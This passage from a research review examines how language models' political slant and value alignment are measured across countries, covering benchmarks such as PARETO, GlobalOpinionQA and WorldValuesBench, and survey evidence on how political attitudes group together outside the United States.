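A population of fairly consistent partisans would therefore also give mostly mixed sets. The statistical analysis is also limited because each participant answered only four of the 20 questions. The researchers are probably still right to define sides by issue, because doing so has little downside when the left-right axis fits and avoids errors when it does not.

Stray and colleagues chose American issues for their benchmark, drawing on national polls and the topics in Model Slant. The issues include the Electoral College, birthright citizenship, the Second Amendment and federal student debt. All the raters were in the United States. Stray and colleagues would like to see the method applied elsewhere, but doing so would require new issues, prompts and raters. Researchers elsewhere might also lack the decades of polls used to identify the sides in the American benchmark.

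The team would also have to decide how many sides each issue has. Stray and colleagues assume two for every issue and suggest a clustering rule for other cases. If a researcher allows k positions, the rule guarantees a place to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. The 38% of Americans who want abortion to be illegal in all or most cases would be guaranteed a place with three positions but not with two. In Sweden, where 95% want it legal, opponents would be guaranteed a place only if there were 20 positions.

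The rule leaves k to the researcher, who must decide whether Swedish opponents of abortion count as a side. If they do, requiring equal approval gives at most 5% of Swedes as much influence over the answer as the rest. Stray and colleagues allow for a version in which approval is proportional to each side's size, but did not choose it for their own study.

### International raters without political positions

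PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, record what people in several countries think of models' answers. Stray and colleagues explain why neither would work for their test, though both look like natural starting points for a less American one. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so their approval can't be compared on a shared set of answers, and the data do not include their positions on the issues. Community Alignment has no political prompts.

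A test of equal approval requires many people's judgments of answers to the same political prompts, along with a record of those people's political views. PARETO has these data only for Americans. A developer could learn a good deal from the international datasets about how people in different countries like a model to respond, but not whether supporters and opponents of a policy in one of those countries would both accept the same answer.

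Giving a short argument for each side worked on a wide range of American issues, but the result may not carry over to other countries. Some participants disliked any answer that included the other side, and nobody knows how common this reaction would be on, say, the status of a religious minority in India. Without a comparable Indian test, developers could also fail to notice if tuning on American issues raised a model's American score but made it less balanced on Indian issues.

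A few tests use another country's politics. The company Vetto has built one around Brazil's 2026 election. In part of it, a simulated user presses the model to take a side, and the model scores well if it declines cleanly and gives a principled reason. This is a sensible check, but it does not measure what Brazilians on either side think of the model's answers. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal can be free of slant and still win little approval.

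Choosing the issues and sides for a Brazilian or Indian version of PARETO would probably be harder than funding it, because it requires knowing how opinion in the country divides. Stray and colleagues paid participants $2.25 at first and later $3.00, or between about $17,000 and $22,000 for all 7,434 people, before the recruitment platform's fees.

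## How political attitudes are grouped outside the United States

Political scientists studied how people's positions on different issues group together long before researchers began measuring the politics of language models. Their findings show how much an American left-right axis leaves out when it is used to describe political attitudes in other countries.

### Why opinions come in bundles

Much of the later research starts from *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964). Converse called the link between a person's opinions "constraint", meaning how well we can predict the person's other opinions from one we know. For example, an American who opposed expanding Social Security, the public pension scheme, was probably a conservative and probably also opposed nationalizing industries, federal aid to education and steeply progressive income taxes.

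Logic explains little of how political attitudes are grouped. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower taxes and a smaller deficit, but Converse reports that Americans who favoured more welfare services were also keener on cutting taxes. Combinations that seem natural to outsiders can also be accidental. The Shakers, an American religious sect, withdrew from the secular world much as the Amish did, but they prized machinery and built a prototype of the washing machine. Visitors who knew the Amish had expected the Shakers to dislike machinery too.

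Converse gives more weight to social causes. People in similar positions in society often have similar interests, and therefore similar opinions. A very small number of people also assemble opinions into packages, and everyone else learns from them "what goes with what", often without learning why. These packages can change. In 1964, the American temperance movement, which campaigned against alcohol, looked like a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

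If people learn these packages from politicians and commentators, those who pay little attention to politics should have less consistent opinions. Converse examined interviews from the 1950s in which a national sample of Americans explained in their own words what they thought of the parties and candidates. Only 2.5% relied on an abstract scale such as liberal-conservative, and another 9% mentioned one without using it much. The largest group, 42%, judged the parties by how they treated groups such as farmers or workers. The rest talked about good and bad times or a single policy, or gave no political reason.

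These figures are about seventy years old, and Americans have sorted themselves much more neatly since. But if people learn the packages from their own country's politicians, there is no reason to expect the American packages in Kenya or Japan. More recent evidence also points to social causes. Coppock and Green (2022) found no sign in an elite sample that changing one opinion changed related ones. Their experiment suggests that elites may hold consistent packages partly because people are more likely to criticise them for inconsistency.

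### Opposing groups with the same score

An invented example shows what happens to a left-right score when the packages differ. Suppose that a researcher scores people on two issues, taxes and abortion, from −1 (left in the American sense) to +1 (right), and averages the two scores. Each country has two equally large groups:

| | Taxes | Abortion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, first group | −1 | −1 | −1 |
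| Country A, second group | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Country B, first group | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Country B, second group | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The axis separates the groups in country A perfectly. In country B, the groups also disagree about everything, but both score 0, so they would all appear as centrists in a summary that used left, centre and right.

A language model that always sided with the first group in country B would also score 0, and the researcher would report it as neutral. Asking the model for "both sides" wouldn't help if it gave the American ones, (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), because nobody in country B holds either combination. A chart with separate axes for the two issues would place country B's groups in opposite corners, which avoids the problem as long as nobody averages the axes and the country's main disputes are about those two issues.

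Real countries are less tidy than either of these. If each issue splits the population in half, the share of people whose two positions match is:

share with matching positions = (1 + r) / 2

The correlation between the two issues, r, is 1 in country A, where everyone's positions match, and −1 in country B, where nobody's do. If the issues are unrelated, r is 0 and half the population scores 0 on the axis, even though everyone takes an extreme position on both issues. The axis therefore misdescribes many people even where the American pairing is absent rather than reversed.

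### A test in 99 countries

*Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) uses World Values Survey data from 325,802 people in 99 countries to examine which pattern is typical. The data come from 229 national samples dating from 1989 to 2014.

The researchers measured two economic attitudes and three cultural ones: views on abortion and homosexuality, on immigration, and on women's role in the workforce. The first economic attitude, which they call social welfare, combines views on income inequality with views on the government's responsibility to provide for people. The second is a preference for private or government ownership of business. They coded each answer so that a higher number was further right, then correlated every cultural attitude with every economic one within each country.

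The table gives the percentage of countries in which each correlation was positive (as expected from the American pairing), not statistically distinguishable from zero (middle column), or negative.

| Attitudes compared | Positive | No clear relation | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion and homosexuality, with welfare | 15.3 | 46.9 | 37.8 |
| Abortion and homosexuality, with ownership | 20.8 | 43.8 | 35.4 |
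| Immigration, with welfare | 11.1 | 42.0 | 46.9 |
| Immigration, with ownership | 7.4 | 34.6 | 58.0 |
| Women's role, with welfare | 12.2 | 51.1 | 36.7 |
| Women's role, with ownership | 8.2 | 57.8 | 34.0 |

The American pairing is the least common result in every row. Malka and colleagues correctly emphasise that the reverse pairing is more common, but most of the reversals are small. The average correlations range from −0.013 to −0.058. Even at −0.058, the formula above gives 47% of people with matching positions and 53% with mixed ones. With about 3,300 respondents per country, a correlation as small as 0.034 is statistically significant. The typical country is therefore much closer to having unrelated issues than to country B.

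The short questionnaire probably makes the relations look weaker than they are. The two questions in the welfare measure correlated at only 0.22 on average, and noisy measures pull correlations towards zero. But random noise would not turn positive correlations into negative ones, so it can't explain why the reverse of the American pairing is more common than the pairing itself.

Only some of the reversals remained when the researchers pooled all the countries and controlled for sex, age, education and income. The relation between views on welfare and views on abortion and homosexuality disappeared, but the relations involving immigration stayed negative. People who opposed immigration were slightly more likely to want redistribution and government ownership. An American scale would place the first view on the right and the other two on the left.

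The American pairing did appear weakly among people with a strong interest in politics in developed and culturally liberal countries. Converse's account predicts this, since these people hear the most talk of left and right. Most people who design political tests for language models presumably belong to this group, which may be one reason the axis seems so natural to them.

Malka and colleagues suggest that many other people choose between protection and freedom. Someone who feels insecure may want both traditional norms and a government that guards against poverty, while someone more secure may want neither. The data fit this explanation. In the two survey waves that asked about personal values, people who valued security and tradition more were further right on every cultural measure and further left on every economic one. More education and higher income had the opposite associations.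 These are correlations, as the researchers say, so they do not show that insecurity causes anyone's political attitudes.

### Eastern Europe and the legacy of communism

The reverse pairing is more common in formerly communist countries than elsewhere. Right-wing views on abortion and homosexuality went with left-wing views on welfare in 77.8% of formerly communist countries, compared with 22.5% of other countries. Right-wing views on immigration went with left-wing views on business ownership in 84.0% of formerly communist countries and 46.4% of others.

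In *Party Competition and European Integration in the East and West* (2006), Marks, Hooghe and colleagues found a similar contrast between political parties. They used a 2002 survey in which 238 experts rated 98 parties in 14 Western European countries and 73 in nine Central and Eastern European countries. They placed each party on an economic scale and a cultural one. The cultural scale runs from what they call green, alternative and libertarian positions to traditionalism, authority and nationalism.

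In the West, 81 of the 98 parties combined left-wing economics with libertarian culture or right-wing economics with traditional culture. In the East, 50 of the 73 combined left-wing economics with traditional culture or right-wing economics with libertarian culture, and only five were both economically left-wing and culturally libertarian. With libertarian culture placed on the left, as in the United States, the correlation between parties' economic and cultural positions was 0.64 in the West and −0.45 in the East.

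Marks and colleagues trace the difference to the established order that parties in each region defended or opposed. Communist governments had provided more economic equality than market economies and had suppressed dissent and unconventional ways of life. After communism fell, reformers wanted both free markets and open politics. Parties that appealed to people who had lost out, such as pensioners, farmers and manual workers, defended economic equality and traditional authority. In the West, where the established order was capitalist, its defenders tended to be traditionalists and its critics were more often libertarian on cultural questions.

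Some Western labels are still useful in the East, where social democrats, Christian democrats, conservatives and liberals had positions similar to those of their Western counterparts. The difference between the regions came mostly from the radical left, farmers' parties and radical nationalists, which were all more traditional and more left-wing on the economy in the East. Eastern countries also differed from one another. Hungarian parties competed mainly over culture and the nation, while Czech parties competed mainly over the economy.

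European integration, an issue with no American counterpart, fits the axis differently in each region. In the East, parties further right on economics were more likely to support it (a correlation of 0.52). In the West, the correlation was only 0.04, because both the radical left and the nationalist right opposed it. Vachudova and Hooghe (2009) argue that in both regions a party's position on Europe follows from its place in its own country's politics. A researcher would need to know which country a question was about before labeling a model's support for European integration as left or right.

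The expert ratings are from 2002, before any of these Eastern countries joined the European Union, and some of the parties have changed a great deal since, so the ratings should not be used to compare a model with today's Hungarian or Polish parties. They do show that two groups of democracies on the same continent can combine economic and cultural positions in opposite ways.

### China's own political compass

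In 2007, graduate students and researchers at Peking University built a quiz known as the Chinese Political Compass. It has 50 statements and the same four answer options as the political compass test. Its makers consulted experts to find statements that reflected debates in China. One statement is that Western multiparty systems do not suit China in its current state, and another is that modern Chinese society needs Confucianism.

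Pan and Xu, in *China's Ideological Spectrum*, analysed the answers of 460,532 people who completed this quiz between 2012 and 2014. Most were young men, and 21% were in Beijing, so the researchers drew a sample of 10,000 that matched China's urban population by province, age and sex. They then tested which groupings of the statements best explained the answers.

The best model had three dimensions: democratic versus authoritarian institutions, economic policy combined with social values, and nationalism. Positions on the three were strongly correlated. People who preferred authoritarian rule tended to favour state intervention in the economy, traditional values and a nationalist foreign policy, while those who preferred democracy tended to favour markets and sexual freedom and to be less nationalistic.

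China therefore has something like a political spectrum, but an American left-right scale would not show it. A person at one end supports state ownership, which counts as left, and traditional values, which count as right. A person at the other end takes the opposite position on both. If a researcher averaged the two scores, both people would score near the middle, as in country B. The word "left" can also mislead American readers. The senior Communist Party leftists who resisted market reforms did so partly because they feared the reforms would bring in Western individualism.

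However, a Chinese respondent's position on this spectrum predicts their other opinions only modestly, so replacing the American axis with a Chinese one would solve only part of the problem. Guessing each answer from the average response was right 61% of the time. Knowing a person's position on the main dimension raised this to 69%, and two further dimensions raised it to 73%. Pan and Xu compare this with about 79% for one dimension in American surveys, though the comparison is rough because the questions differed and lopsided answers are easier to guess. SCCEI's *Is there a Political "Left" or "Right" in China?*, a Stanford research brief, describes the groupings as stable over time.

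According to a commentary in ChinaFile, the study is welcome as the first large-scale data on these divisions, but a voluntary online survey should not be used to measure how many Chinese people lean each way. Weighting by age and sex does not correct for who chooses to take a political quiz. This self-selection matters more for estimates of how common opinions are than for findings about which opinions go together. The quiz also omits questions about gender and ethnic relations, and including them might change the spectrum.

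### Issues that the American axis leaves out

Malka and colleagues asked whether the same five attitudes go together everywhere. Their method can't show whether those attitudes are the ones that divide a country. India, for example, was in their data, but none of the five attitudes is about caste or the rights of religious minorities.

According to the Centre for Policy Research's page on their book *Ideology and Identity* (2018), political scientists Pradeep Chhibber and Rahul Verma argue that Indian politics has its own ideological divisions, though many observers had called it non-ideological. The two central divisions in their account are over statism, the extent to which the state should dominate and regulate society, and recognition, which concerns whether and how the state should accommodate marginalised groups and protect minorities from the majority. Their evidence comes from national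 election surveys and the debates of the assembly that wrote India's constitution.

The Western idea of left and right came from conflicts that accompanied the rise of nation-states, such as those between labour and capital or church and state, according to The Book Review's *Competing Ideas in Ideological Debates*. Chhibber and Verma think these conflicts don't capture the main debates in a society as ethnically diverse as India's.

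Both Indian dimensions have some parallels in American politics. Disputes over recognition include those about quotas for disadvantaged castes in education and government jobs, which resemble American arguments about affirmative action. Statism, as The Wire describes it, covers both economic intervention and state-led social reform. An Indian who wants the government to leave markets and customs alone would have something in common with an American conservative, so a left-right axis would probably capture part of Indian opinion.

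Other issues divide people differently than they would in the United States. India has separate family laws for different religious communities, and politicians have long argued over replacing them with a single civil code. The best-known advocate of a single code is the Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party, and many of its opponents see the proposal as a threat to minorities. An American might expect the secular left to support a single code and the religious right to resist it. The dispute makes more sense as one about the recognition of minority communities. A researcher who scored support for a single code as left-wing because it is secular would wrongly place the Bharatiya Janata Party on the left.

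In South Korea, policy towards North Korea is one of the main disputes between the parties. Liberals have generally favoured dialogue and economic cooperation, while conservatives have put more weight on military deterrence and the alliance with the United States. South Koreans also speak of progressives and conservatives, but an American questionnaire would miss much of what those labels mean there. The economic meaning of "conservative" also has a different history. Park Chung-hee, the military ruler whom many South Korean conservatives admire, directed credit and industry through the state in the 1960s and 1970s.

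### The case for a general left and right

The left-right axis is also popular outside the United States. Malka and colleagues call the dimension ubiquitous in politics and accept that it describes differences between parties and politicians in many countries. Voters in many countries also recognise the words, which is why the World Values Survey can ask people to place themselves on a scale from left to right.

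Defenders of the axis can also define it without mentioning taxes or abortion. John Jost and other psychologists connect the right with resistance to change and acceptance of inequality, and the left with the opposite attitudes. They trace the right's attitudes to a need for security and certainty. In Malka and colleagues' summary of the theory, people with a strong need of this kind want to preserve both traditional ways of life and the existing economic hierarchy, so cultural and economic conservatism should usually occur together.

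A definition this general can be applied to local issues, since a researcher can ask which side of any dispute favours equality or change, even in countries where gun control is not debated. There is also evidence that the two attitudes are connected. *How different are cultural and economic ideology?* (2020), a review of public opinion research, reports that cultural and economic views are often moderately correlated, and sometimes strongly, but that the size and direction of the correlation vary between countries and individuals.

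Defining left and right by attitudes to both change and inequality causes difficulty in Eastern Europe. For someone who had lived under communism, defending economic equality could mean resisting change, and accepting more inequality could mean welcoming it. Either position is on the left by one part of the definition and on the right by the other. Defenders of the definition could reply that equality matters more than change, but then the axis is mainly about equality and can't be expected to predict views on sexual morality.

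The theory is best supported on culture, since people with a stronger need for security were more culturally conservative in every analysis that Malka and colleagues ran. Malka and Soto (2015) argue that this need draws people to cultural conservatism directly, while its effect on economic views depends on competing influences, including what people hear in political debate. Left and right also remain useful for describing parties where politicians bundle positions that way, as most did in Western Europe in 2002. It still makes sense to ask whether a person, or a model's answer, favours more or less equality. The data do not support inferring someone's cultural views from their economic ones, or averaging the two into one score, without checking how they are related in that person's country.

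The way political attitudes are grouped outside the United States affects an argument that language models are bound to lean left. Models are commonly trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) contends that harmlessness and honesty favour the left, so researchers who treat a left-wing lean as a defect are in effect arguing against that training aim.

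Hagendorff describes left and right by personality traits, moral values and the records of governments, rather than resting his case on Jost's definition. He cites research finding that left-leaning people are more open to new ideas and that left-led governments reduce inequality. He also draws on a theory that liberals' morality centres on harm and fairness, while conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Developers train models to avoid harm and unfairness but, he says, do not instruct them to honour authority or tradition.

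His best point is that if people on one side more often deny climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines, a model that answers accurately will agree more often with the other side. He cites a study in which training models to be more truthful on factual questions increased their left-wing lean. Researchers should take this seriously when they choose test questions, because a test that scores accepting climate science as left-wing will count accuracy as bias.

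The rest of the argument does not show that the lean is inevitable. If the lean comes partly from developers leaving out loyalty and authority, it depends on a choice they could have made differently. The traits of left-wing people do not determine how a model should answer a question about tax rates. Some of Hagendorff's evidence on governments, including the research on emissions and life expectancy, comes only from the United States.

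The larger problem with Hagendorff's argument is that it treats left-wing views as one package. A model that avoids demeaning minorities and defends personal freedom would be culturally liberal, but in Eastern Europe in 2002 the parties closest to it on those questions mostly favoured free markets. In China, respondents who shared its views on sexual freedom also tended to want less state control of the economy. Also training a model to respect authority might bring it closer to American conservatives, but in China that change would suit people who favour state intervention in the economy. Even if Hagendorff is right about the values that developers build into models, their place on the political spectrum varies by country.

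## Cross-national surveys as the reference population

Political attitudes combine differently from country to country, so researchers can't infer what people elsewhere think from American answers. They need surveys from those countries, and two common sources are Pew's Global Attitudes Survey and the World Values Survey (WVS). Tests that use these surveys replace the American reference population, but they are much weaker at describing political divisions within each country.

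### GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice questions and the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. They measured a model's similarity to a country by Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over the questions.

"Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models" tested one of Anthropic's models in three ways. Given the questions as the pollsters had written them, the model gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. Adding "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" made its answers most similar to those of people in the named country. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have this effect. Even in Russian, the model's answers stayed closer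 to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion.

A model's answers can differ widely even from those of the country it most resembles. On a question about whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The model was about 40 points away from the Americans, nearly as far as the Americans were from the Russians. A ranking of countries by similarity shows only which population a model differs from least, not that the model shares that population's views.

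Naming a country in the prompt can also replace one error with another. About 31% of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer a probability of 0.8% by default, about 30 points too low, and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would respond, about 43 points too high. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose that answer. Its explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity, roughly the expected stereotype of Russians.

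The method of prompting can reverse a language model's answer. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests. When they asked in English how someone from Turkey would respond, the answer was yes, which matched the view of 57% of Turks. When they asked the question in Turkish, the answer favored free speech. Turkish opinion is so divided that neither answer represents the country well.

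The questions are less international than the respondents. Pew's Global Attitudes Survey supplied 2,203 of the questions, or 86%, and the WVS only 353, so an American pollster still chose most of what the model is asked. Pew's international polls cover many subjects, but they have long included questions about the United States and its president. A Kenyan's answer to such a question is a real Kenyan opinion, though it may have little to do with what divides Kenyans from one another. Pew also doesn't ask every question in every country, so the scores of two countries can come from different sets of questions. Other projects that use the dataset inherit these features, as *Modular Pluralism* did for its country results.

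### WorldValuesBench

*WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) used only the WVS. The survey's seventh wave interviewed 94,728 people in 64 countries or territories between 2017 and 2022. Everyone received the same 290 questions, and some countries added their own modules. The first 259 questions cover subjects such as social values, trust and economic values, and the other 31 cover the respondent's background, including age, religion and income.

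The researchers kept 239 of the first 259 questions as value questions, dropping those whose answers have no natural order, those specific to a country or region, and those that make sense only after another question. They took 42 facts about each respondent from the rest of the survey and the interview records. They then paired each respondent with every value question that person had answered, which gave about 21.5 million examples. In each one, a model has to predict the answer from the person's background. The researchers assigned 70% of respondents to training and 15% each to validation and testing.

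Running a model on millions of examples would be expensive, so there is also a smaller test. It uses 36 questions, the first three from each of the survey's 12 themes, and groups people by continent, by urban or rural area, and by four levels of education. This gives 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 groups, 46 of which had enough people. With five people from each group, the test has 36 × 46 × 5 = 8,280 examples. The model predicts each person's answer from a prompt that gives their country, type of area and education.

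For scoring, the researchers rescale all answers to run from 0 to 1 and calculate the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the real ones. The table shows the percentage of the 36 questions on which each model's distance was below a threshold:

| Model | Below 0.2 | Below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 11.1% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.0% | 33.3% |

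The two smallest models did worse than a baseline that spreads answers evenly over the options. Adding the person's background to the prompt made them do worse, but it helped Mixtral and GPT-3.5. All four models are long out of date, but researchers still use the test.

A threshold of 0.2 is generous. Pew's AI respondents gave no negative answers about Donald Trump, yet their distance of 0.19 would have passed.

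The percentages in the table also pool everyone who answered a question, about 230 people from six continents, so errors about different groups can cancel out. Scoring the groups separately would reveal these errors, but each group has only five people per question. Although the prompt names the country, people are grouped by continent, so Nigerians and Egyptians with the same education and type of area would be in one group.

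### The Inglehart-Welzel map

Many researchers summarise WVS answers on a map with two dimensions, devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The vertical dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the horizontal one from survival to self-expression values. Ten questions or short sets of questions determine a position:

| Dimension | What the questions cover |
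|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | Importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, abortion, whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence |
| Survival to self-expression | Happiness, trust in other people, homosexuality, signing petitions, priority for order and stable prices or for free speech and a say in government |

Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, describe how to place a model on the map. A statistical method called principal component analysis first finds the two weighted combinations of the ten answers that best account for the differences among real respondents. A country's position is the average of its people's scores on these combinations. The researcher then gives the model the same questions, applies the same weights and rescales the two results:

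horizontal position = 1.81 × first score + 0.38

vertical position = 1.61 × second score − 0.01

A respondent who scores 1 on both would therefore be at (2.19, 1.60), towards the self-expression and secular-rational corner.

Researchers have placed models on this map since at least 2021–22, when the work reported in *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used it for Google's LaMDA and PaLM. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Tao and colleagues (2024) found that five GPT models were close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Greco and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, was in the secular and self-expression corner when it answered without a persona.

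The map is useful for research on pluralism partly because neither axis is left-right. But none of the ten items is about taxes, redistribution or who should own businesses, so a social democrat and a free-market liberal who agree about God, abortion and obedience could occupy the same point. The two axes also account for only 39% of the variation in individuals' answers, even on the ten items that define them.

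Some of the questions required for the map, such as those about happiness and signing petitions, make little sense for a model. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) exclude happiness from their test in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* because such questions do not apply to a language model. If a model says it is "rather happy", its position moves towards self-expression for a reason unrelated to how it handles anyone's values.

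The map avoids American party labels, but its dimensions come with a theory of modernization. Inglehart and Welzel argue that industrialization tends to move societies from traditional towards secular-rational values, and that the security and education of post-industrial economies then favour self-expression, which supports democracy. They accept that religion and history leave lasting differences between countries. The label "survival", however, implies that one set of views comes from material insecurity, and a devout person who disapproves of homosexuality might well give a different reason. Someone who rejects the theory can still use the survey's answers, but has less reason to use its axes.

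Greco and colleagues use the map to study personas, or invented people whom a model imitates. They chose ten traits that the WVS measures, such as religiosity, trust and national pride, and formed all 93,312 combinations of their levels. The model wrote a short biography for each combination and then answered the survey as that person. On the 36 questions from Zhao and colleagues, similarity to real demographic groups averaged 0.792, where 1 is a perfect match, or 0.809 when weighted by group size. Two other small models gave similar results.

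These high scores aren't strong evidence that a model knows what any population thinks. The prompt already states how religious or trusting each persona is. The researchers acknowledge that every combination of traits is equally common, so the personas' answers are bound to be spread out. Zhao and colleagues had already found that an even spread of answers can beat a weak model on these questions. The experiment is better evidence that a model can stay in character once it has been given a description.

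### Asking in the local language

Developers might hope that a model prompted in Danish will reflect Danish values without further instructions. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether this happens in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, using three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o.

The researchers asked each model to imagine surveying a number of random people about a topic and to write down their answers, rather than give its own opinion. The prompt did not name a country. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled each answer as for or against. The researchers then used a rank correlation to compare the share in favour of each topic with the share in the joint data of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. A model scores well if the topics its imaginary people support most are also the ones real people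 support most.

The researchers defined US-centric bias as a closer match with American values than with the values of countries where people natively speak the language. All six models showed it in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese, so the bias varied by both model and language. The size of a language's online presence might explain the differences between languages, since Portuguese has far more speakers than Danish or Dutch, but four languages are too few to test this.

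Models with better language skills did not reliably match local values better. Among the Gemma models, those that scored higher on language tests were also closer to local values in all four languages. For OpenAI's models this was true only in English, and in Dutch the relationship was negative. The consistency of a model's answers mattered more. In the study's statistical model, going from random to perfectly repeatable answers was associated with an increase of 0.62 in the correlation with human values. The best correlations between models and human values were only about 0.4, whereas most of the countries in the study correlated with one another at 0.7 to 0.95. These are different kinds of correlation, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the models resembled any one country less than the countries resembled each other.

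Other evidence is more favourable to using the local language. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that changing the language was effective in over 82% of 240 cases across eight models, ten countries and three baselines. By default, the models were close to opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile, and further from opinion in Myanmar and Egypt. However, the success rate does not measure the size of the improvements, and results from newer models give little reason to expect a large effect from language alone.

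### Four ways to mention a country

Wedgwood and colleagues put 101 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) to four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, in 13 combinations of language and country. They changed only the prompt, which either gave the question in the local language or added "I am from [country]", "Answer as if you are from [country]", or "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?"

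Their measure is:

improvement = distance before − distance after

"Before" is the distance between the model's plain English answer and the population's answers, and "after" is the distance for the new prompt. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Language only | "I am from" | "Answer as if" | "How would someone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
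| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

For three of the four models, using the local language made the answers slightly less like those of the people who speak it. Asking the model to predict a group's answers worked best for every model except Claude, for which it tied with role-play. The researchers conclude that predicting what a group thinks, playing a member of the group and adapting to a user from it are different tasks. This matters for pluralistic alignment because a model that predicts Egyptian opinion fairly well may still answer an Egyptian user much as it answers an American.

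Even the larger improvements look modest. For GPT-5.4, the best prompt reduced the average distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini's slightly higher figure is based on fewer questions, since only 79% of its answers were usable with that prompt, compared with 96.7% of GPT-5.4's.

However, the distance could never have fallen to zero, because the model had to choose a single answer while the population gave many. If half of a country chooses one end of a scale and half the other, every answer is at a distance of 0.5. Some of the remaining distance therefore comes from disagreement among people, so the improvement figures are safer to use than the distances.

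The country cue helped most where national differences are well known. GPT-5.4 improved by 0.187 on religion and science and by 0.111 on economic fairness and work. Religiosity was the easiest value for all four models to adjust. Trust in institutions was much harder. GPT-5.4 predicted far too much trust in India and failed to predict the unusually high trust that people report in China. Qwen's answers on democracy and on trust moved slightly in the wrong direction. Improvements were also small for the United States, Canada and Great Britain, probably because the models' default answers already resembled the answers people give in those countries.

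Models built for a particular language also fell short. Jais, an Arabic model, got worse at predicting the views of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco when tested in Arabic, while all four general models improved. Airavata, a Hindi model, came close to Claude for India but remained well behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini. These models are much smaller than the general ones, so the comparison doesn't show that local training is useless.

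The results are also evidence against using a single scale. When prompted for a country, GPT-5.4's answers moved closer to those of the country's people on both religion and state responsibility for the economy. Claude's answers moved closer on religion but slightly further away on the economy, a difference that a left-right average would have hidden.

### What country averages conceal

GlobalOpinionQA gives each country one set of percentages per question. Durmus and colleagues recognise that this leaves out much of the disagreement within a country. The percentages show that people disagree, but not who disagrees with whom.

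Suppose half of a country wants lower taxes and half wants to ban abortion. These could be the same people, or the two halves might not overlap at all. The percentages are the same either way, so a model could match the country perfectly on each question and still misrepresent every political group in it. Researchers can tell these cases apart using the survey data, which include each person's answers to all the questions. Malka and colleagues used these records to study issue bundling in 99 countries. Scoring one question at a time loses this information. WorldValuesBench keeps the individual records, but its scoring loses the information too.

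*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) looks more closely at variety within countries. It selects ten countries with low or high ethnic diversity and compares their WVS answers with those of ten models, each tested with six prompts. But ethnic diversity is a poor guide to political division. South Korea, for example, is ethnically very homogeneous, but its parties are sharply divided over policy towards North Korea.

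How much does a person's country matter, compared with their place in society? Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, have the best evidence on this. They used the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024, and put 47 of its questions to ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They then calculated how close each individual respondent was to each model:

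similarity = average of [1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options]

The models were closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians, and the gap of 0.090 between the two was larger than the gap within any of the 15 social characteristics examined. For instance, Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and people who live comfortably on their income scored 0.039 higher than those who find it very difficult to live on theirs. More educated people were also closer to the models.

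Bulgaria and Sweden differ in income, education and religion, so social characteristics might explain the gap between them. To check this, the researchers reweighted each country's respondents so that all countries had roughly the same social make-up. The differences between countries hardly shrank. For GPT-5.5, their standard deviation fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241.

Country alone accounted for 7.3% to 27.8% of the variation in individuals' agreement with a model, depending on the model. This was about as much as, or more than, all 15 social characteristics together. Combining country and social characteristics raised the figure to between 27.8% and 42.8%. Nationality is a reasonable place to start, but more than half of the variation remained unexplained for every model, even with social characteristics included.

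The choice of questions affects this result. On 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as how much respondents identify with a described person, country mattered much less for most models. Several of the other questions concern gay rights, gender equality or climate change, which European countries have debated very differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average similarity, 0.745, but this may partly reflect its tendency to choose the middle of the scale, since a middle answer is never very far from any other answer. The researchers checked whether such habits could explain their main findings about countries and groups, and concluded that they could not.

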